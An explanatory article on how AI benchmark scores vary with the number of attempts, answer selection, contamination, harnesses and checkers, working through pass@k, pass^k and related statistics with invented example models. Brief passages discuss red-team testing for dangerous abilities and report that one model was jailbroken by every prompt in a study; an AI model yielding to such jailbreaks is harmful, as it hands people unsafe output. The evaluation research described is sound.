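# Comparing AI capability claims by the conditions under which they were verified

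## What a capability score depends on

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardised tests. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and researchers, investors and governments use them to judge how fast AI is improving.

A school exam board decides in advance how often a candidate may sit the paper, what the candidate may bring and who marks the scripts. With an AI benchmark, whoever runs the test makes many of these decisions, so two testers can make them differently and still publish percentages under the same benchmark's name. A test's verification conditions are the facts a reader needs to interpret such a percentage.

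### From task to score

Suppose a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is tested on fixing a bug in a computer program. The model receives the task through a harness, which is software that adds instructions to the task, gives the model tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, and records the model's output. Many writers call the part that lets the model use tools and work in several steps a "scaffold".

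The model then makes an attempt, or sample, which is one complete run at the task from a fresh start. The tester may allow one attempt or a thousand. If there are several, there must be a way to select the answer that counts. A checker then determines whether that answer is correct. For a program, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the repaired code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. For other tasks, it may be an answer key, a human grader, a second language model working from written criteria or, in formal mathematics, a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. Each task is marked as a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of tasks passed.

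Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* examines this process stage by stage and finds that the result could change at nearly every one. Even before those stages, the model itself is a source of variation.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

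In practice, the same prompt often doesn't produce the same answer. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) trace the variation to this rounding, because the order of the sums depends on what else the chip is processing at the time. The software developer Willison (2025), quoting a paper on the problem, attributes it mainly to changes in server load, because providers process requests in batches whose size varies with that load. Other people's requests can therefore affect the answer to yours. The numerical effect is tiny, and Fu and colleagues found that it matters mainly where the model was undecided, with a token's probability between 10% and 90%. But one different token early in a long answer can change all the later reasoning.

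A model usually has some probability of solving a given task, rather than always succeeding or always failing, and that probability differs from task to task.

A hypothetical model called Tern is tested on an invented benchmark of 100 tasks. It always solves 30 of the tasks, solves another 40 on about half of its attempts, and never solves the remaining 30. With one attempt at each task, it should score about 50.

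A second invented model, Plover, also scores 50, but it solves the same 50 tasks every time and never solves the other 50. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that users can find and work around failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks each time.

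### The verification conditions

A capability score depends mainly on six conditions: the number of attempts, how answers were selected, prior exposure to the tasks, the tools and settings, who ran the test, and how answers were checked. Official advice on recording these conditions is recent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Six months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

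The simplest condition to vary is the number of attempts. If Tern gets ten attempts at each task and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, its score rises to 70. If all ten must succeed, its score falls to 30. Both scores can come from the same thousand runs. Researchers write pass@1 for the single-attempt score, pass@k for at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k for k successes out of k. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports such numbers together, as a floor and a ceiling around the average. This would distinguish Tern from Plover, whose floor and ceiling are both 50.

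The tester could reach 70 only by using the answer key to pick the correct answer out of ten. Someone with a new problem has no key and needs another way to choose. Majority vote submits the most common answer. Suppose that on 30 of Tern's 40 wavering tasks the wrong answers differ from one another, so the right one wins the vote, while on the other 10 every wrong attempt makes the same mistake and the vote is right about half the time. Tern then scores about 65. Best-of-n instead submits the answer that a scoring procedure ranks highest. It could reach 70 if the procedure ranked correct answers first, but could fall below 50 if it ranked fluent mistakes above them.

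Prior exposure, or contamination, is harder to see from outside. Suppose that 20 of the tasks, a typical mix of easy and hard, were published online with their answers and that the page was in Tern's training data. If Tern reproduces all 20 answers, its single-attempt score rises from 50 to 60, although it still solves only half of the other 80 tasks. An outsider could not detect this from the score alone. The usual defence is to use held-out tasks, which the tester keeps from the public and from developers. NIST has launched a programme of tests on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy helps but does not fully solve the problem. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that training tasks can closely resemble test tasks that nobody has leaked.

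Tools and settings range from the wording of the prompt to how long the model may reason. If Tern may run code, it might always solve 10 of the tasks it used to always fail, and score 60. If instead the harness cuts off long answers and makes Tern fail 10 of the tasks it always solved, it scores 40. Epoch AI reports gaps of about this size on a widely used coding benchmark, where changing only the scaffold moved one model's result by up to 11 percentage points and another's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) concludes that a score reflects the model and harness together, even though it is usually published under the model's name alone.

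Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between model rankings produced with different scaffolds. It was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error. The test machine also affects results. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describe how a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

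Some settings matter little. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for one model on a science benchmark of 198 questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. It is also not obvious that every model should get the same settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to mark all answers by the same standard but to decide how far to standardise the prompts based on the purpose of the test, since a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor measure of what the model could do. It insists, however, that testers tune their prompts on different tasks from the ones they report.

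Who ran the test matters partly because scores vary by chance. Nearly three in four of Tern's single-attempt runs will score between 47 and 53. A developer who ran the benchmark five times and published the best result would typically report about 54, even though every figure in the announcement would be true. This is a reason to ask how many runs there were, but perhaps not to assume the worst. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on that science benchmark with its reruns and found that most agreed closely. However, the benchmark is multiple-choice, so the tester has few decisions to make; a test with tools and long tasks involves more. Outside testers also make mistakes, which can lower a score. For example, some companies that host models for others return empty or truncated answers, which a harness may simply mark as wrong.

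A capability score also depends on who or what checks the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three options: automatic tests are cheap and repeatable but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form, language model judges are more flexible but vary from run to run, and human experts are slow and expensive. The guide also warns that when a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

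A lenient checker inflates a score most when the model gets many attempts at each task. Suppose the checker on Tern's benchmark passes one wrong answer in ten. With a single attempt per task, the score rises from 50 to 55. With ten attempts, if one passing answer is enough, it rises from 70 to about 90, because the checker has ten chances to pass a wrong answer on each of the 30 tasks that Tern cannot solve. Correcting for one condition at a time would miss most of that error.

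Tern scored between 30 and 90, although the model never changed. The scores of real models also vary, and one model has two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

### Existence claims and rate claims

Except for the scores inflated by leaked answers or a lenient checker, Tern's results are all correct, but they measure different things. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly an announcement claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. For attempts and selection, whether they match depends mostly on which of two kinds of claim the announcement makes.

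An existence claim is that a system has produced a correct answer at least once, while a rate claim is about how often it succeeds under stated conditions. Tern's 70 is a count of existence claims, one for each task it solved at least once in ten attempts. Its 50 is a rate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between abilities that are absent from a model, partially present and robustly present. A single success rules out absence but doesn't show that an ability is robustly present.

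For scientific discovery, it is mostly enough to show that a system succeeded at least once (an existence claim). A correct proof found on the four-thousandth attempt establishes a theorem as well as one found on the first. The checker must be strict, and there must be some assurance that the proof was not already in the literature. The number of attempts still matters for estimating the cost and for predicting whether the system will solve the next problem. Kapoor and colleagues favour a few long, realistic trials over large benchmarks for finding the limit of what AI can do, but they accept that a one-off success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt. They recommend publishing success rates per dollar or per number of attempts alongside the best result. They also consider a single success useful as an early warning, since what works today only under favourable conditions may soon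 be common.

Unattended deployment requires a high success rate on the right tasks. Researchers at Princeton University note that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work and still be unfit to run alone. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares hard benchmarks to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres to expose weaknesses. A driving examination has a different purpose, and its result supports a different decision. How often a system fails in service depends on what its users ask of it. Of two firms that had read the same score of 50, one whose requests all resembled Tern's 30 easy tasks would think the system flawless, while one whose requests were all hard would cancel the contract.

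Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes very different evidence from showing that it lacks one. A single success that others can reproduce is enough to show that a model can, for example, give working instructions for a weapon. To show that it can't, a tester has to rule out success on any attempt, with any prompt and any tools. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result tells a tester who sends 520 harmful requests, gets no harmful output, and wants to know whether the model misbehaves at some suspected rate or at half that rate. If the suspected rate is one in a hundred, the clean result shifts the odds almost fourteenfold towards the lower rate. At one in a thousand it shifts them by a factor of about 1.3, and at one in a hundred thousand hardly at all. Testers can also learn more from each attempt by probing more skilfully,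 so they don't always need a bigger benchmark.

This matters for decisions about release. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that AI companies justify deploying a model partly by pointing to an upper limit on its risk. An upper limit is a claim about what the model cannot do, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability. A test that allows one attempt and no tools looks strict, but it is misleading for this purpose because it would miss about half of Tern's 40 wavering tasks, and a person who meant harm could try again.

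## The mathematics of repeated attempts

Tern, the hypothetical model from the last section, could score 30, 50 or 70 from the same thousand runs. Basic probability explains why. Readers can also use it to work out how much a score from many attempts implies about a score from one, which ranges from a lot to almost nothing.

Most of the calculations make the simplifying assumption that the model has a fixed probability p of success on each task and that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gets the same question in a series of new conversations. It fails if an agent (a model that acts through tools) changes a database and nobody restores it before the next run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly states that its formulas require earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged.

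### Definitions

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. It succeeds on all k attempts with probability p^k. Averaging the last two probabilities over the tasks of a benchmark gives the standard measures.

| Measure | What it reports | Formula for independent attempts |
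|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | chance that a single attempt succeeds | average of p |
| pass@k | chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | average of 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| pass^k | chance that all k attempts succeed | average of p^k |
| Cover@τ | share of tasks solved in at least a fraction τ of attempts | share of tasks with p ≥ τ |

The usual way of calculating pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service agents, which have to get the same request right for every customer who makes it. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) proposed Cover@τ in *Beyond Pass@k* because they thought pass@k gave too much credit for lucky hits.

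Majority vote and best-of-n have no such formula, because p alone doesn't determine their success rates. As Tern's scores showed, a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree, and best-of-n depends on the scoring procedure. If only one wrong answer is possible, the right answer wins a vote among five attempts 68% of the time when p is 60%, and 32% of the time when p is 40%. With more attempts, those figures approach 100% and 0%.

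A vote therefore helps on tasks where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the others, and a benchmark contains both. If every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, it scores 67.5% with one attempt and about 70% with a vote among five. As more votes are added, the score falls towards 50%, because the model ends up getting every question in the harder half wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, list this rise and fall among the known limits of voting. They also note that voting needs many samples when a question has many possible answers, and that it works only for answers that can match exactly, which rules out most essays and programs. The names for voting measures also vary. According to Dragoi and colleagues, "maj@k" can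 mean that more than half of the answers were right, while "cons@k" can mean only that the right answer was the most common one. With many samples, the stricter version is the same as Cover@0.5.

Best-of-n can submit only an answer that the model has produced, so its success rate cannot exceed pass@n. Chen and colleagues tested one model on 164 programming problems, and it solved 37.7% of them with a single sample per problem. When they took 100 samples per problem and submitted the program with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the benchmark's own unit tests to choose among the samples, it solved 77.5%. Someone with new problems and no tests could expect a result much closer to 44.5% than to 77.5%.

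### Models with the same average

Dragoi and colleagues compare two models with a pass@1 of 50%. One always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, like Plover in the last section. The other, here called Wren, succeeds half the time on every task. Tern falls between them, as does a fourth model, Heron, whose success probabilities across tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 | Cover@0.8 |
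|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren (half the time on every task) | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Heron (probabilities spread evenly) | 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Tern (30 always, 40 half the time, 30 never) | 50% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Plover (half always, half never) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The order by pass@10 is the reverse of the order by pass^10. Wren is therefore the best of the four for finding new proofs, and Plover is the best for jobs that nobody will check.

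*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run that raised a model's pass@1 by about two points and lowered its pass@64 by about three. Verma attributes this to the model learning to commit to its best approach and no longer trying unlikely approaches that occasionally worked. An announcement could therefore report the same training as an improvement or a decline, depending on which figure it used.

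Cover@τ shows where these differences come from. Wren's Cover@τ is 100% for every threshold up to one half and zero above it, while Plover's is 50% at every threshold above zero. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). A task with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the area under the weight curve between 0 and p. The task counts towards Cover@τ at exactly the thresholds in that range, so averaging over tasks gives the result.

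When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover curve. When k = 10, thresholds below 0.1 get 65% of the weight, and when k = 100 they get practically all of it. At large k, pass@k therefore measures little except whether the model has some chance of solving each task. The same argument applied to p^k gives pass^k a weight of kτ^(k−1), which is concentrated at high thresholds. When k = 10, thresholds above 0.9 get 65% of the weight.

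The ranking of methods can depend on which threshold of the curve is used. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of one model with several methods, including GRPO and PPO, and tested them on integration problems. GRPO scored higher on pass@1, with 59.7% to PPO's 57.9%. But the model trained with PPO solved 55.7% of the problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GRPO.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

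Testers never know p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. They could make k attempts at each task and note whether any succeeded, but this records only a yes or no per task, and the result varies a lot from one test to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts at each task, where n is larger than k (200 in their paper, for k up to 100), and count the successes, c. They then calculate the probability that a random selection of k of those n attempts would contain at least one success.

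Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(n, k) possible selections, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures. The estimate is therefore

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If two of ten runs succeed and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them include only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.778.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Any five of the ten runs are five independent attempts, so they contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. The average over all 252 selections therefore has the same expected value. Chen and colleagues derive this result algebraically by summing over every possible number of successes.

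A simpler method puts the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672. This is equivalent to drawing five runs and putting each one back before drawing the next, so one failed run can count as several failures.

The difference between the two results looks puzzling because, if p is 20%, the true pass@5 is 0.672, which is what the simple method gave. But a tester who makes ten runs will see exactly two successes only about 30% of the time, so a comparison of the methods has to include the other outcomes too.

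| Successes in 10 runs | How often, if p = 20% | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.996 or more | 0.969 or more |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The simple method gives estimates that are too low on average, though it is correct when the observed rate equals the true one. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. The gap narrows as n grows, so a developer who drew more samples would seem to have a slightly better model.

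For pass^k, Yao and colleagues give the corresponding estimate C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of selections of k runs that contain only successes. Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 0.222. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.328, so this time the simple method overestimates.

Neither estimator works when k is larger than n, so ten runs cannot give a pass@100 without some further assumption. And n has to be the number of complete, independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes test software that used the number of unit tests as n instead. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, but entering n = 10 and c = 4 into the formula yields a pass@5 of 97.6%. A program that passes two of five tests gets 100%. On simulated submissions, three agents scored between 96% and 98% with the mistaken calculation and between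 0 and 12.5% with the correct one. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how many published scores contain it.

### What one figure implies about another

An announcement often gives only one of these measures, and a reader may want another. Pass@1 is always at most pass@k, because the average single attempt can't do better than the best of k attempts. It is also at least pass@k divided by k, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If a developer reports a pass@8 of 85%, pass@1 could be anything from 10.6% to 85%.

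Pass@1 is at the lower end of that range only if no task is solved by more than one of its eight attempts. A system could achieve this by trying eight different methods on each task, of which exactly one works. If the attempts are independent, successes will sometimes coincide, so the minimum is higher. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so for a given average p, pass@k is greatest when every task has the same p. In that case, an 85% pass@8 corresponds to a p of 1 − 0.15^(1/8), or 21.1%. If p varies between tasks, pass@1 must be higher than that. The range for independent attempts is therefore 21.1% to 85%, which is still wide enough to include both a poor assistant and a good one.

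Estimating a many-attempt score from a single-attempt score is just as uncertain. If attempts are independent, a model with a pass@1 of 90% can have a pass^8 between 43% and 90%. It is 43% (0.9^8) if the model fails one time in ten on every task, and 90% if it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks. If attempts can depend on one another, the minimum drops to 20%, because each of the eight attempts could fail on a different tenth of the tasks.

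When testers publish success rates for both single and repeated attempts, readers can infer how a model's failures are distributed. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on simulated requests to an online shop. It succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, and on about 25% of requests when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. The second figure would have been about 2% if every request had been equally hard for the model, and 61% if it had always failed on the same requests. The model therefore handled some requests dependably and many others only sometimes.

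*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks of one type. The model succeeded at least once on 54.2% of the tasks and all three times on 31.2%. It therefore succeeded once or twice on 22.9% of them, which puts its average success rate across all attempts between 38.9% and 46.5%.

All of this assumes that both figures describe the same system with the same settings, which may not be true even within one paper. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their models the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when there are 100 attempts. A developer who reports each score at its best temperature is describing two configurations of the model, so the limits no longer apply to that pair of scores.

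### Why the benchmark average improves slowly

On a single task, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it fails ten times in a row with probability 35%, and a hundred times in a row with probability 0.003%. Yet in several experiments the average failure rate over a benchmark fell much more slowly, as a power law, so each doubling of the attempts removed a constant fraction of the remaining failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how both can be true.

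Heron's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average failure rate after k attempts is the area under (1 − p)^k between p = 0 and p = 1, which is 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts per task, Heron has failed every attempt on 10% of tasks. This falls to 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. The figure for Wren, which has the same pass@1, is 0.2% after nine attempts.

The difference comes from Heron's hardest tasks. After k attempts, it has solved nearly every task on which p is well above 1/k, so the unsolved tasks are mostly those on which p is around 1/k or less. Doubling the attempts halves that threshold and so roughly halves the number of tasks beneath it. The chance that all k attempts at a given task fail still falls exponentially with k, but it falls slowly for the tasks that remain.

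Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b). For Heron the density is constant, so b = 1. When more tasks are concentrated near p = 0, b is smaller and the failure rate falls more slowly. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an average failure rate that falls as a power law must come from a distribution of this shape.

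They checked this against records of Pythia, a family of small open language models, making 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare. On each problem this fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems followed a power law, with b ranging from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Halving the average took about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. Heron would need only twice as many.

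The rule depends on having tasks that are extremely hard but not impossible. On a task where p is exactly zero, more attempts don't help, so Tern's failure rate will never drop below 30%. If no task is very hard, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does on each individual task. Schaeffer and colleagues found one such case in data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. One model, Llama 3 8B, was jailbroken by every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

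### Guessing

When a task has few possible answers, random guessing can score well if k is large. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that testers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program that picks from these at random is right 0.1% of the time. The probability that at least one of 1,024 guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. In general, a guesser that makes as many attempts as there are possible answers has about a 63% chance of being right at least once.

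Dragoi and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. One set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and the model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Its Cover curve fell quickly, and the model solved few of the problems in even a fifth of its attempts.

This objection weakens as the number of possible answers grows. Drawing characters at random won't produce a correct 200-line program or a formal proof, so a high pass@k on such tasks shows that the model can sometimes do them. On tasks with short answers, pass@k is more informative when published alongside the guesser's score. A majority vote would also expose the guesser, because its chance of being right stays at one in a thousand however many answers it samples.

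### Checkers that accept wrong answers

So far the checker has always been right. Suppose instead that it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and that a system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. Each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

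p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If p and f are both 5%, an accepted answer is correct 51% of the time, whether the checker accepted the first attempt or the thousandth. More attempts make it more likely that the system submits something, but no more likely that the submission is correct. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that resampling cannot lift a weak model above this limit, however many attempts it makes. A weak model therefore can't match a stronger one whose single attempts are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. The limit doesn't apply with a proof checker, because its f is zero.

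The problem is worse on a whole benchmark, because the answers accepted on later attempts come mostly from hard tasks. Take a checker with f = 5% and a model that, on each attempt, has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and a 1% chance in the other. Accepted answers are correct 95% of the time on the easy tasks and 17% of the time on the hard ones. With one attempt per task, about 90% of accepted answers come from easy tasks, and 87% of accepted answers are correct overall. The share that is correct falls to 71% with ten attempts and 56% with unlimited attempts.

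If wrong answers do harm, the system should give up at some point. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one does harm L. An attempt at a task is worthwhile only if p is greater than (1 − p)fL. With f at 5%, a task with p = 50% is worth attempting even if the harm from an error is 19 times the value of a correct answer. A task with p = 1% isn't worth attempting if the harm is more than about a fifth of that value. A user can't tell in advance which tasks are hard, but a long run of rejections suggests that a task is, so it makes sense to stop early. When Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on a set of simple programming tasks, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing cost nothing, and for some weak models it was zero.

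The value of f depends on the model as well as the checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, presumably because their mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, which seems to contradict this, but the formula allows both. If a weak model has p and f both at 5%, 51% of its accepted answers are correct. If a strong model has p at 50% and f at 10%, its wrong answers pass twice as often, but it produces fewer of them, so 91% of its accepted answers are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore advises measuring the checker's error rate again whenever the model changes. It also warns against relying on a panel of language model judges, because judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

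Automatic marking can wrongly accept solutions on mathematics benchmarks with an answer key, too. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand. Both scores generally rose with the number of samples, but a gap remained between them at every sample size, and the share of wrongly accepted solutions was larger on harder benchmarks.

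### The expected cost of a success

A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs $2 and p is 5%, the expected cost of a success is $40. The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average. The first 20 attempts will all fail 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 attempts.

For a set of finished runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides the total cost by the number of successes, and requires the total to include failed attempts, the repair of anything they broke, and human review. Review can be the largest part of that total. Suppose the $2 attempts go through the checker with p and f both at 5%, and a person then spends $100 worth of time reviewing each accepted answer. On average, the person reviews 1.95 accepted answers for each correct one, so a correct answer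 costs $40 in computing and $195 in review.

The number of attempts per success also depends on how long the tester keeps going. With one attempt per task, Wren and Heron both need two attempts per success. If the tester then retries only the failed tasks, Wren still needs two attempts per success in every round, but Heron needs more each time. After k rounds, Heron has 1/(k + 1) of the tasks left, and another round solves 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the total, so each new success takes k + 2 attempts. After 98 rounds, that is 100 attempts. An average over the entire run would hide how many attempts the last few successes took, and that number is the better guide if the next problem is hard.

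### Uncertainty with few runs

A single run records each task as a success or a failure, even though the model's chance of succeeding may be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Much of this error cancels out over a benchmark. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard deviation of the score is 5 points for Wren, about 3 for Tern and zero for Plover. Averaging the score over several runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. These figures measure only the variation between runs, and don't include the uncertainty about whether another 100 tasks would have been equally hard.

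The error grows when someone extrapolates from one attempt to many. A task that failed once looks like a task with p = 0, which no number of attempts would solve. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) measured this error on a set of mathematics problems. Predicting Qwen3-8B's pass@k on each problem from the result of a single answer gave a mean squared error of 0.054 at k = 1 and 0.154 at k = 64. A small program trained to estimate p from the model's internal activity did better at large k, and its error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range.

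Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails ten times out of ten, p could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, p could still be as high as 3%, and a model with p = 3% has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates across all tasks and using its shape to estimate how many of the tasks with no successes are very hard rather than impossible. On artificial data where the power law's exponent was known, their method predicted it with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fitting. Its estimates would be wrong if the real distribution had a different shape near zero, where there are no observations to correct the fit.

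Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of p, the model's chance of solving a task in a single run. Before the test, they treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and a second formula gives its standard deviation. Two successes in ten runs give an estimate of 25%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. No successes in ten give 8%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, where the usual textbook formulas would give zero for both. Averaging the estimates over all tasks gives a benchmark score with its own margin of error, and Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' margins overlap.

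If all models get the same number of runs, this method ranks them as pass@1 does, so its contribution is the margin of error. Its score can be misleading when there are few runs. With one run per task, a model that gets 90% of the tasks right receives an estimate of 63%, because the method starts by assuming that success and failure are equally likely, and one run per task does little to shift that.

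Hariri and colleagues tested the method on eleven models and four mathematics competitions, with up to 80 runs per question. They counted how many runs each measure needed before its ranking settled into the ranking at 80 runs. On one competition the Bayesian score needed about 27 on average and pass@k about 49; on another, they needed 44 and 70. On the two AIME exams, pass@k often failed to settle at all. However, the 80-run ranking used as the standard was based on average accuracy, which favours a measure that orders models the same way. Wren and Plover tie on that standard but are 50 points apart on pass@10, and more runs won't remove that difference between the measures. The experiment is good evidence that pass@k needs more runs than pass@1 to produce a stable ranking, but it doesn't show which of the two is right for a given claim.

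## Experiments that give models many attempts

When most tests allowed one attempt per task, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave small, cheap models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and recorded how many problems they solved at least once. This experiment produced the power laws that Schaeffer and colleagues explained. The models are long outdated, but researchers still copy the design, and many later arguments about repeated attempts start from the experiment's results.

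### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems. Two were school mathematics with short answers (GSM8K and the harder MATH). The other three, which had automatic checkers, were formal proofs, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in open-source software. Every attempt started afresh from the same prompt, so attempts differed only because of random sampling. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four sets. A DeepSeek model made only 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt there is a whole session of reading and editing code.

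The share of problems solved at least once (pass@k, which the paper calls coverage) kept rising on all five sets, in most cases over a 10,000-fold increase in attempts. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Some very weak models gained a great deal with 10,000 attempts. Google's small Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems, and the even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

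Part of that last gain was probably lucky guessing, since the MATH checker compared only short final answers. On the programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues instead suspect that Pythia scored zero because it had seen too little code in training, though both explanations may be right.

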